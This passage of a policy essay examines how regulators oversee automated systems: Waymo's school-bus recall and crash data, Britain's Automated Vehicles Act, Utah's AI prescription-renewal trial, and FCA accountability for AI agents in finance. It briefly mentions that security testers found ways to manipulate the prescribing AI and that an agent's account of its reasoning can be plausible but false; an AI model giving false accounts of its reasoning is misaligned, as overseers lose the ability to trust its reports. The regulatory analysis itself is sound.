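In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the violations the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not concluded that the fix was inadequate, and some of the later violations may have had other causes, such as a remote assistant's mistake. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's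 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Regulators depended much less on the company here than in the Cruise case. The bus in Austin had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arm, so there was a record of the violation that Waymo did not control. This is a good "fire alarm" in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, because the people who raise it have their own evidence. It works for school buses because the violation is obvious on video. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a car that brakes a little too late for cyclists.

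NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo recalled its software twice more that year, once because cars might drive into floodwater and once because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways. Both times, the company limited where or when its cars could drive while it worked on a repair. Limits like these contain a fault before anyone fully understands it, and California's DMV can now impose them itself.

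### What the crash records can settle

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. The most independent comparison is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund. Waymo also publishes its own figures, and it worked with the reinsurance company Swiss Re on a study of insurance claims, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes.

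| Comparison | Driverless miles | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Human drivers in the same places and years | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where Waymos drive | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
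| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims of human drivers | 88% fewer property damage claims; 92% fewer injury claims |

Waymo's researchers also published a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a separate analysis of crash types, reports that the study found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Companies report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so to make the comparison fair, the IIHS researchers decided crash by crash which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They kept 64 driverless Waymo crashes, while human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. A few doubtful judgments could not explain a gap that wide. The results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more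 in Austin, where the sample was small.

One fair objection to the comparison is that the human drivers include drunk, exhausted and texting ones, and many of their cars are old. Swiss Re partly addressed this by also comparing Waymo with people driving recent models, and the reductions were nearly as large, at 86 and 90 percent. Nobody has a reliable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition.

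There is very strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on city streets like those where it already operates, but too little data to show whether they have fewer fatal ones. The American road death rate is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles of average driving would involve about three deaths. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would have two or fewer by chance more than a third of the time. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and combines them with serious injuries instead.

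Waymo's comparison also leaves open how safe its cars are on freeways, which it excludes because the company has driven too few miles on them, and in snow, which is rare in the cities it serves. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) cautioned that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance. Crash rates also omit other harms. The school-bus fault does not appear in the injury figures because no Waymo hit anyone as a result, and a fire engine stuck behind a stopped taxi does not appear either.

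Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so the agencies also depend on Waymo to supply its mileage voluntarily. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Without mileage, NHTSA cannot tell from its own data whether one fleet is more dangerous than another. California's new reporting rule gives its DMV the mileage, but only for driving in California.

### Nobody inspects a human driver's mind

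Regulators license human drivers without examining how their brains work. A teenager gets a license after a short road test, and the state then mostly waits for tickets and crashes. It is hard to see why a regulator that accepts this should need to understand software before it lets a car drive. Waymo's 271 million miles equal about 20,000 years of driving by an average American, far more evidence than anyone has about a new driver.

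Software is also easier to correct than human drivers. A ticket improves one driver at best. If a regulator can find a software fault and make the company fix it, every car in the fleet improves, and the improvement doesn't fade with time. Waymo changed the software in more than 3,000 cars in 12 days.

This is a serious objection to Allen's argument because it casts doubt on the step from full automation to the need for software expertise. The objection largely succeeds for everyday crashes, which are frequent, visible and mostly small. An agency that knows how many crashes a fleet has had and how many miles it has driven can tell whether the fleet is getting safer or more dangerous, and can take cars off the road if necessary. A statistician would be more useful for this than a programmer.

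But a short road test works for people partly because the examiner is a person too. The examiner doesn't have to check whether someone who can merge into traffic and yield to pedestrians also understands why a school bus has stopped, because they almost certainly do. Software can drive well for millions of miles and then treat a stopped school bus as a vehicle it is delaying, so passing a test of one ability is much weaker evidence that it has the others.

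Human drivers also make mistakes mostly independently, so when one misjudges a turn, drivers in other cities don't make the same mistake. Waymo's cars all run closely related software, so a fault in one is probably in the others. Waymo had about 3,000 cars at the end of 2025 and reportedly plans a fleet of 20,000. Such a fleet could crash much less often on average than human drivers do, but its worst possible day could be much worse than theirs. Waymo reduces this danger by installing updates gradually, which limits how many cars have a new fault before somebody notices it.

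Software updates create a further problem, because the agency's evidence may be about a version the company has already replaced. A human driver changes little in the months after passing a test, but an update in August 2025 changed Waymo's cars while the company held the same permits. Waymo's published crash rates combine all of its software versions, so a fault in the newest one would barely change them.

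In the first half of 2026 Waymo drove between three and four million miles a week. At its average crash rate, that distance would produce two or three injury crashes a week. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about five. An official would need roughly a month of data to be fairly sure that the increase wasn't due to chance, and might need years to detect a change in the rate of deaths. To judge an update before it reaches the road, the agency needs someone who can assess the company's tests, so it still needs the expertise Allen asked for.

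The school bus case also shows that correcting a whole fleet at once helps only if the correction works. Waymo's fix reached every car within two weeks, but NHTSA took almost a year to open a formal inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

California added most of its controls after something had gone wrong, while Britain tried to write them in advance. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, before any company ran a driverless taxi service in the country. The Act followed several years of work by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission.

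Under the Act, the government must authorize a vehicle before it can legally drive itself. To qualify, the vehicle must be able to drive safely and lawfully without a person watching the road. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the one in the American crash studies, which use an average that includes drunk drivers. It is also harder to measure, because there are no mileage figures for careful drivers only.

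Each authorized vehicle must have an authorized self-driving entity, a company responsible for making sure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally, including after an update. This company is usually expected to be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. A person sitting in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If nobody is in the driver's seat, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown.

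Britain's Act closes the ticketing gap more firmly than California's notices do. If a driverless taxi made an illegal U-turn in London, officials could hold the company responsible for the violation. They could fine the company, order it to correct the cause or compensate people, or restrict, suspend or withdraw its authorization.

The Act also addresses the problem the DMV had with Cruise. Companies and operators must share safety information with the government, and it is a crime to give false information or withhold information that is relevant to safety. Sentences are heavier if the deception is connected to a later death or serious injury. Each company must nominate a senior person to answer for the information it provides, and prosecutors can charge that person as well as the company. A Cruise manager in that position would have had a strong reason to make sure officials knew that the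 car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. But it is difficult to prove that a person knowingly withheld something, as American prosecutors found when a jury acquitted Boeing's chief technical pilot.

British officials will be able to gather their own information instead of relying entirely on companies to be honest. Ministers must monitor how authorized vehicles perform in use and publish a report every year. They can also appoint independent inspectors to investigate incidents, with powers to enter premises and collect evidence. The inspectors are meant to find out what happened and prevent it from happening again, without deciding who is to blame. Britain already investigates air and rail accidents this way. Witnesses may be more open with an investigator who isn't trying to punish them.

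The Act gives officials good legal tools for getting information from companies, but regulators still need people who can judge that evidence. Officials may be unable to assess a safety case for a neural network even if the company hides nothing. Much will also depend on the detailed regulations, such as how closely officials must examine an update before it reaches the cars. Requiring full evidence every time may delay fixes that would save lives, but letting companies decide which updates are minor could repeat the FAA's mistake with MCAS.

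The government is introducing the Act in stages. In June 2025 it announced that companies would be able to run small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme in the Act. A taxi-like pilot also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. San Francisco had no such veto in 2023. The government plans to have the full system of authorization, monitoring and penalties in place in the second half of 2027, so no company has yet been subject to it.

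## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it suspend some state rules so that companies could test AI. A company applies for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", in which state agencies promise not to enforce particular laws against it for a limited time. The office's early agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions, according to the National Law Review. In October 2025 the office signed one with Doctronic, a company that offers a free medical chatbot and paid video visits with doctors. The agreement lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions, which the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals.

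Utah's permission widens in stages, like California's permits for driverless cars. But Utah gave it partly to find out whether to let AI renew prescriptions. The trial is therefore a good test of the word "until" in Allen's claim, because an agency may be unable to learn much about a new kind of software before anyone uses it.

The later stages would be fully automated, but Utah has moved toward them slowly. Seven months into the trial, a doctor was still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state was still only planning to reduce human oversight.

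### How a renewal works

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. A Utah resident opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside company, and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.

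If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and send it to a pharmacy, which must be told that the renewal came from an AI. The AI cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Doctronic charges $4 for each renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

The original list had 192 products. Some are mild, such as vitamin E and melatonin, while others treat high blood pressure, diabetes and depression or prevent blood clots. Injectable drugs and controlled substances, such as opioids, are excluded.

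The AI must pass a case to a doctor if the case is complicated, raises a safety concern or contains conflicting information, such as a Surescripts record showing that the patient's own doctor has since changed the dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point.

### From 250 patients to a monthly sample

For the first 250 patients, a doctor must review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Full automation begins with patient 251, when the AI starts issuing renewals before a doctor reviews them. Doctors still review every renewal afterward for the first 1,000 of these patients, then check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

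Accounts of the first threshold differ. Becker's reports it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Doctronic's list has nine classes, so by that count doctors might review 2,250 prescriptions before the AI acted alone in all nine. Under the signed text, if 250 patients each renewed one drug, there would be an average of 1.3 patients per drug, and doctors might never see a renewal of some drugs on the list.

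Even a perfect record on 250 patients would prove fairly little. If 1 renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, the first 250 would have a 78 percent chance of including none. After 250 successes, the formula that engineers used for Sizewell B gives 99 percent confidence only that fewer than about 1 renewal in 55 is dangerous. After 2,250 successes, the figure falls to about 1 in 490.

Monthly sampling is also poor at catching rare mistakes, because the sample has to include a mistake and the reviewing doctor has to recognize it. If the AI issues 10,000 renewals in a month and 10 of them are dangerous, a 5 percent sample has a 40 percent chance of including at least one of the 10, and a 10 percent sample has a 65 percent chance.

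The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before moving to the next stage, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no required scores. It also doesn't require Doctronic to start counting again if it changes the AI, whereas at Sizewell B a repair to the software meant restarting the tests. The second stage may already have become less demanding, since Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10 percent of cases in that stage rather than all of them.

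### Reports, liability and the power to stop

Doctronic must send the office a monthly report with the number of renewals the AI approved and denied, how often doctors agreed, and a random sample of cases. It must also report complaints and any patient harm it learns about.

The state gave up some formal authority for the length of the trial. Its Division of Professional Licensing, which normally disciplines doctors, agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal was to be named as the prescriber. After the first stage, the clinician named on a prescription could therefore have no real authority over it.

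Patients kept their right to sue Doctronic. But in its terms of service, the company asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Becker's reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello still found the contract unclear about who is responsible for the AI's mistakes, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

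The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, after which ordinary licensing law applies to Doctronic again. The agreement also expires 12 months after signing, though the office can extend it once, by up to 12 months. An expiry date helps a regulator with little expertise because permission ends without anyone having to prove that the software is dangerous.

### The evidence before launch

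Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 percent of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Company scientists wrote the study, and it had not been independently reviewed, according to the Associated Press report *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026).

The study also tested a different task, urgent care, where someone arrives with a new problem such as a sore throat. When a prescription is renewed, the patient may have taken the drug for years, and the doctor has to notice what has changed. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before launch and was mostly accepting the company's word.

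### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the trial. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and sent the other 28 percent to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing doctor agreed 91 percent of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed the cases where the first had not agreed. At least one of the two doctors approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals.

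At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would want more information about 65 of those, and about 22 would get neither doctor's approval. Under full automation, all 720 patients would get the drug.

The 97 percent figure is biased in the AI's favor. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the extra review could only raise the rate of agreement. A second doctor might have objected to some of the renewals that the first approved.

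The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare noted that the sample was small. More seriously, the doctors judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney disease and the AI did not ask about it in the right way, the doctor would not know about it either, and the two would agree. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to Utah's medical board in June that agreement rates do not by themselves establish safety. It wanted evaluators to look for important problems the AI had missed, and warned that doctors may trust a computer's recommendation too readily.

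The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This is a reasonable standard for assessing judgment, since doctors often differ, but it does not detect errors that arise when both the doctor and the AI lack a relevant fact.

The AI was also often too careful. Doctors thought 31 percent of the cases it sent them did not need a doctor. The state welcomed this caution in a new system, but Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The agreement rates would then come from an earlier version of the AI.

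The effect on patients is less clear. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the program, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that about three months into the trial, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside security testers had found ways someone might manipulate the system. Officials replied that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that the AI was blocked from dispensing controlled substances. That block addresses the fear that addicts would trick the AI into supplying opioids, but it does not prevent a patient from persuading the AI to renew another drug that has become unsafe.

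### The medical board's objection

The state medical board found out about the trial after it launched, although Doctronic's proposal had presented it as a chance for the board to learn. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a fresh decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who go without one may stay on unsuitable drugs for years. Its chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that blood thinners, for example, become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

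The state refused the board's request the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a doctor still reviewed every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The department described the board as advisory and invited it to help review the data, but complained that the board should have approved its letter in a public meeting.

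The refusal was defensible for the first stage, in which a doctor still approved renewals. It was less adequate as a response to the board's concern about later stages. Perrone reports that the five specialists overseeing the program included no doctors. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported suspension and argued that an office with expertise in technology should defer to the board on medicine. It also warned that a hurried doctor can approve renewals without properly reviewing them, so that even the first stage offers less protection than it seems to.

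Supporters of AI in medicine suspect that doctors are protecting their income. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, told Perrone that the opposition came mainly from economic fears. Doctors have money at stake, but less in renewals than in most of their work. Mello observed in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that doctors who renew prescriptions by email are usually not paid for it. She thought the trial deserved serious analysis for that reason.

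### What the state changed

In its May memo, the office addressed the critics' complaint that the AI could not see patients' medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not blood pressure readings, kidney tests or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. Officials replied that many renewals already happen with little information. Doctors covering for a colleague approve requests in batches, and a Utah pharmacist can supply an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. They acknowledged that the comparison has limits, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and past records matter most in long-term illness.

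Officials also weighed the risks against the harm done when people stop taking their medicine, which by one estimate contributes to 125,000 American deaths a year. That estimate doesn't measure how many deaths Doctronic could prevent, because people stop for many reasons, including cost and side effects.

The memo discusses requiring access to patients' records, but officials chose a softer rule. Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and must record the reason if they decline. About 22 percent of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, and a strict rule might have excluded many of those who stood to gain most.

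Officials were stricter about particular drugs. They removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on three drugs that prevent clots would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any worrying answer would go to a doctor. These patients would also need laboratory results on file, a doctor's visit after about 90 days, and another review every six months. Officials proposed similar limits for steroids and one diuretic. The changes were sensible, but they also showed that the original list included drugs that need routine laboratory tests, which it was supposed to leave out.

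The state also began an independent review of Doctronic's data and formed a working group with the medical board.

### A doctor or a medical device?

In the United States, states license the people who practice medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic regards its AI as practicing medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. If the AI is a device, Doctronic may need federal approval, and Utah cannot waive federal law. The agreement made Doctronic responsible for getting any federal approval it needed. Its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had applied for approval.

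Whether the software counts as a medical device may depend on the stage of the trial. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that advises health professionals, as long as they can review the basis for its advice themselves. Doctronic could try to rely on that exemption while doctors approve every renewal, but this would be much harder once the AI sent renewals straight to pharmacies. A second federal rule requires prescription drugs to be prescribed by a licensed practitioner, and a court might not accept one who prescribed in name only.

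Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, wrote about the trial with two colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. She thinks it may violate federal law, but told the University of Illinois News Bureau that "it all comes down to the FDA," which could choose not to enforce it. The agency seems inclined to make that choice. A spokesperson told Perrone that the FDA had authorized no AI chatbots, but also stressed its commitment to innovation. A critic who sued to make the agency act would have to overcome the presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney* that courts can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

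The dispute bears on Allen's premise that government lacks the necessary expertise. The FDA has reviewed medical software for years, and Utah's medical board knows a great deal about prescriptions. Neither had approved the trial when it began. Government had too few people who understood both medicine and AI, and it also failed to use the experts it had.

### Whether an agency must permit in order to learn

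Allen would require expertise before permission, but that may be impossible with a new technology, because nobody can know how an AI handles renewals for the general public until the public uses it. Utah's officials similarly wrote in their May memo that nobody could yet describe the safety of AI renewals with confidence, partly because nobody knew what kind of patient would choose them. They added that the value of the data probably outweighed the remaining risk.

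Some knowledge does come only from use. Very rare harms will not appear among 250 patients, and patients may answer a chatbot less carefully once they know that no doctor will read the conversation. But Utah has learned most of what it knows so far with a human in the loop. The flecainide decision followed criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards and advice from clinical experts, and officials could have consulted the same people before launch.

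A regulator can also demand a trial of the actual task before it gives permission. The first AI that the FDA allowed to diagnose patients without a doctor's interpretation looks for eye disease caused by diabetes. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, its developers first tested it on 900 patients in primary care offices. It detected 87 percent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of those without it. Utah could have run a similar test by having doctors decide on renewals using the full medical record, without seeing the AI's answer. Unlike the present comparison, that would have measured what the AI missed.

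The agency can therefore justify a trial most easily when it is meant to answer questions that such tests leave open. Even then, the trial should be small, any harm should be reversible, and the agency should receive the data and be ready to stop the trial.

Utah's trial has been small so far, but the agreement sets no limit on the number of patients in the final stage. The wider program is also growing. By October 2026, other companies were moving into renewals for chronic disease and first prescriptions for acne, according to Yesil, and the state's slides mention about 40 new proposals. The office running the program is still learning from the first trial, and it may struggle to supervise dozens of them if many of these proposals are approved.

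How reversible the harm is depends on the drug. If the AI wrongly renews an allergy tablet, the patient can stop taking it, and the 90-day limit gives someone a chance to notice the error. But a blood thinner can cause a brain hemorrhage, and the damage may be permanent. The May changes improved the trial by bringing doctors back for the riskiest drugs. A stricter trial would have started with the mildest drugs and added others as evidence came in.

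The office receives data every month, but most of it comes through Doctronic. A patient who starts bleeding will go to a hospital and may never tell Doctronic. If so, an independent review of Doctronic's records would also miss the case. The state could look for such cases itself by comparing hospital admissions among Doctronic's users with those among similar patients who renewed through a doctor.

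On paper, the state has full power to stop the trial, but its willingness to do so is harder to judge. Officials rejected the medical board's request within a day, but they also tightened the rules two weeks later and did not rush the AI into its second stage. Their readiness to stop the trial would be easier to believe if they published a pass mark, because at present they can call almost any result good enough. Stopping will also become harder if the trial attracts people who have no regular doctor, because after several years a shutdown would leave those patients needing somewhere else to get their blood pressure pills.

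## AI agents in British financial services

Allen worried about regulators that know less than the firms they supervise. FTX's programmers presumably knew what rules their liquidation software followed, even if the CFTC did not, but a British bank that uses an AI agent may not know enough about its own software either. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that receives a goal, chooses how to reach it, and can act on other systems, for example by making a payment. The bank will often have bought the model from another company, and even that company can't predict everything the agent will do.

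### Responsibility through named people

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, relies heavily on holding individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Parliament created after the 2008 financial crisis, a firm must make named senior managers responsible for the main parts of its business and record each manager's responsibilities. The FCA approves these managers before they start. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can discipline the manager in charge of the area involved for failing to take "reasonable steps" to prevent it. The regime also requires firms to check that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs.

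A regulator can use this system without knowing much about software. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), David Geale, an FCA executive director, said he did not expect his supervisors to examine individual AI models, because "they are not coders". They ask what a product was meant to do for customers, what it did, and what controls the firm has. They also look at complaints. He said firms were adopting AI cautiously because "somebody is on the hook".

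Geale admitted that the FCA would probably not spot a rogue piece of data in a firm's model. It would look for bad results and expect the firm to find the cause. The FCA therefore relies on managers to understand the software, but at the same hearing Tom Mutton, a Bank of England director, cited a survey in which only 34 percent of management felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they used.

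### An agent that moves savings

Suppose a bank offers an agent that moves customers' savings to whichever account pays the most interest. One customer has £40,000 in an account that pays 1 percent, and needs the money in three weeks to finish buying a house. The agent moves all of it to an account that pays 4 percent but requires 90 days' notice for withdrawals. She earns about £300 in extra interest, but can't complete the purchase and loses the £25,000 deposit she has already paid.

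The senior manager responsible for the agent had been fairly careful. The bank had instructed the agent to use only instant-access accounts, and the agent had made no mistakes when the bank tested it on 10,000 simulated customers. But the company that made the underlying model had since updated it, and the new version occasionally misread the terms of savings accounts. The company didn't know about the problem, so it didn't warn the bank.

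The manager could not have foreseen this mistake, and nobody at the bank could have stopped a transfer that took a few seconds. Repeating the tests after the update might not have revealed it. If the new version made the mistake once in 20,000 transfers, it would have a 61 percent chance of passing all 10,000 tests. It would then make the mistake about 50 times in a month of a million transfers.

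The bank might well have to compensate the customer, since firms remain responsible for their services when they use another company's model. But the FCA would have trouble showing that the manager had failed to take reasonable steps. A critic could fairly reply that the manager should have expected some serious mistake, if not this one, and limited the damage the agent could do. The manager would then be answerable for the limits on the agent rather than its individual decisions, but the rules do not yet make clear which limits would be enough.

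### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change consumer finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and found that more than half of the firms in an industry survey were piloting or using AI agents, mostly for limited tasks under human oversight. One in five British adults was open to letting AI make financial decisions for them.

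Mills described five levels of autonomy, each defined by the role left to the person. The table applies them to savings and gives his view of how well the senior managers regime works at each level.

| Person's role | What the AI does | Holding managers responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Explains an account when asked | Works well |
| Collaborator | Compares accounts together with the person | Works well |
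| Consultant | Draws up a plan for switching and asks for preferences | Works well if people properly challenge the AI |
| Approver | Prepares a transfer for the person to approve | Responsibility is clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | Moves money within agreed limits while the person monitors results | Responsibility is clear in principle, but control is hard to demonstrate |

Only the last level is full automation. At that level, and to some extent at the one before it, Mills saw a "potential gap" between what an AI decides and the FCA's ability to identify who is responsible. He attributed the gap partly to the models' opacity and partly to drift, in which a model becomes less reliable as products and customers change. He thought guidance could narrow the gap and that future models might be easier to explain.

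Mills concluded that the regulatory framework was still sound, and reported that no firm had asked for a different system of accountability. Of his seven recommendations to the FCA, four bear directly on control of AI agents:

- The FCA should clarify what counts as reasonable steps when a manager is responsible for an autonomous system.
- Its AI Lab, which helps firms develop and test AI, should learn to assess models independently, so that the FCA does not have to rely on what firms and developers report.
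- Agents that act for consumers should have a verifiable mandate, which states what they may do and which the customer can revoke. Firms should keep records that show what each agent did.
- The FCA should use AI agents of its own to watch for problems across many firms in close to real time.

The other recommendations were closer coordination with other authorities, a free public AI service for financial guidance, and an assessment, within three to six months, of general-purpose chatbots that fall outside the FCA's rules. About 26 percent of people in the review's research trusted such chatbots for financial advice. If the house buyer had used one of them instead of her bank's agent, she might have had no formal way to claim compensation.

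The review's weakness is that it mostly identifies what the FCA needs to clarify without clarifying it. A manager who read it all would still not know whether testing an agent on 10,000 simulated customers was a reasonable step, or whether the bank had to repeat the tests after every update. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA planned to publish a guide to good and poor practice later that year, but no new AI rulebook.

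### Whether the regulators were waiting too long

Six months before Mills reported, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the regulators' "wait and see" approach and said they were not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilizing markets, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). The committee wanted AI-specific stress tests, and guidance by the end of 2026 on how far senior managers should be expected to understand AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties", which would put them under direct supervision by financial regulators.

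The Bank of England rejected the criticism. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, listed its work since 2022, including principles for managing models, a regular survey of firms, and talks with industry. The Bank was also studying AI scenarios for its stress tests and simulating whether AI trading agents might all act alike. Breeden added that firms did not yet seem to use advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, but that the risk could increase quickly.

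The reply shows that the Bank had been paying attention, but much of the work it lists is research and discussion. The Treasury had not designated any critical third parties more than a year after it gained the power to do so. Waiting is reasonable while firms mostly use AI for minor tasks, because early rules might not fit the technology they end up using. Waiting becomes riskier when firms can adopt agents faster than the government can designate a supplier.

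HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026) describes a shared ambition to halve the regulatory burden of the senior managers regime while keeping individual accountability robust. This might be possible, since some of the burden is slow approvals and paperwork, but it will be harder if the FCA also asks managers for more evidence about their AI agents.

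### Who knows what about an agent

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed argument that the present system will not work for AI agents. Reed is a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, and his co-authors are postgraduate researchers. They disclosed generous funding from Microsoft for the project and took sole responsibility for their views. Microsoft sells cloud and AI services to financial firms, so it has a stake in how regulators treat suppliers.

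Regulation normally assumes that a firm understands the risks of its business and can control them. Reed and colleagues argued that neither assumption holds for AI agents, because the relevant knowledge is split among several companies. The developer trains the model and knows its general weaknesses, but not how people will use it. The deployer adapts the model for a particular purpose, often with less technical skill than the developer. The user, such as a bank, knows its customers and what it wants the agent to do, but may not know where the model tends to fail.

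In the savings example, the developer knew it had updated the model, the deployer knew how the agent read account terms, and the bank knew that some customers might need their money quickly. Anyone who had known all three might have thought to test the combination.

The companies may not share what they know because they consider it confidential. A supplier may also not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may appear only when several companies' work is combined. The last case resembles Perrow's normal accidents, except that the parts belong to different companies. A contract that requires suppliers to answer the bank's questions would help only if the bank knew what to ask.

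Reed and colleagues also argued that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective. After an ordinary failure, investigators find the cause and the regulator tells other firms to guard against it. An AI agent may do something different when investigators repeat the same request, and its explanation of its reasoning may be plausible but false. Even if investigators establish what happened, they may learn little about whether that agent or a similar one will do it again.

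This argument is a little too pessimistic. Regulators can learn from the frequency of failures even if they can't explain any one of them, as they do with driverless taxis. If the savings agent locks up a customer's money once in every 20,000 transfers, the FCA can measure that rate and demand a lower one. But the rate may change with the next update, and customers will have lost money by the time anyone measures it.

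Firms also have an incentive not to monitor their agents closely, because monitoring creates evidence that regulators can later use against them, and a firm that monitors little can plausibly say it didn't know. Reed and colleagues expected some firms to prefer ignorance. The FCA could reduce this incentive by punishing a failure to monitor more severely than a mistake that the firm found and reported.

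### Bringing suppliers into regulation

Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but extend regulation to its suppliers and act before harm occurs. Contracts are one way to do this. When firms outsource important work, the FCA already requires them to make sure suppliers disclose significant problems, cooperate with regulators and allow inspections. Similar terms for AI could require a developer to announce updates in advance so the bank could test them before using them. Suppliers will probably resist making promises about how an agent will behave, because they can't predict it either.

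The critical third parties regime would apply directly to the largest suppliers. They would have to assess themselves every year, run tests based on possible disasters, and practice responding to incidents. But the regime is aimed at failures that could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The update in the savings example would cause about 50 serious losses a month at one bank, which is unlikely to threaten either.

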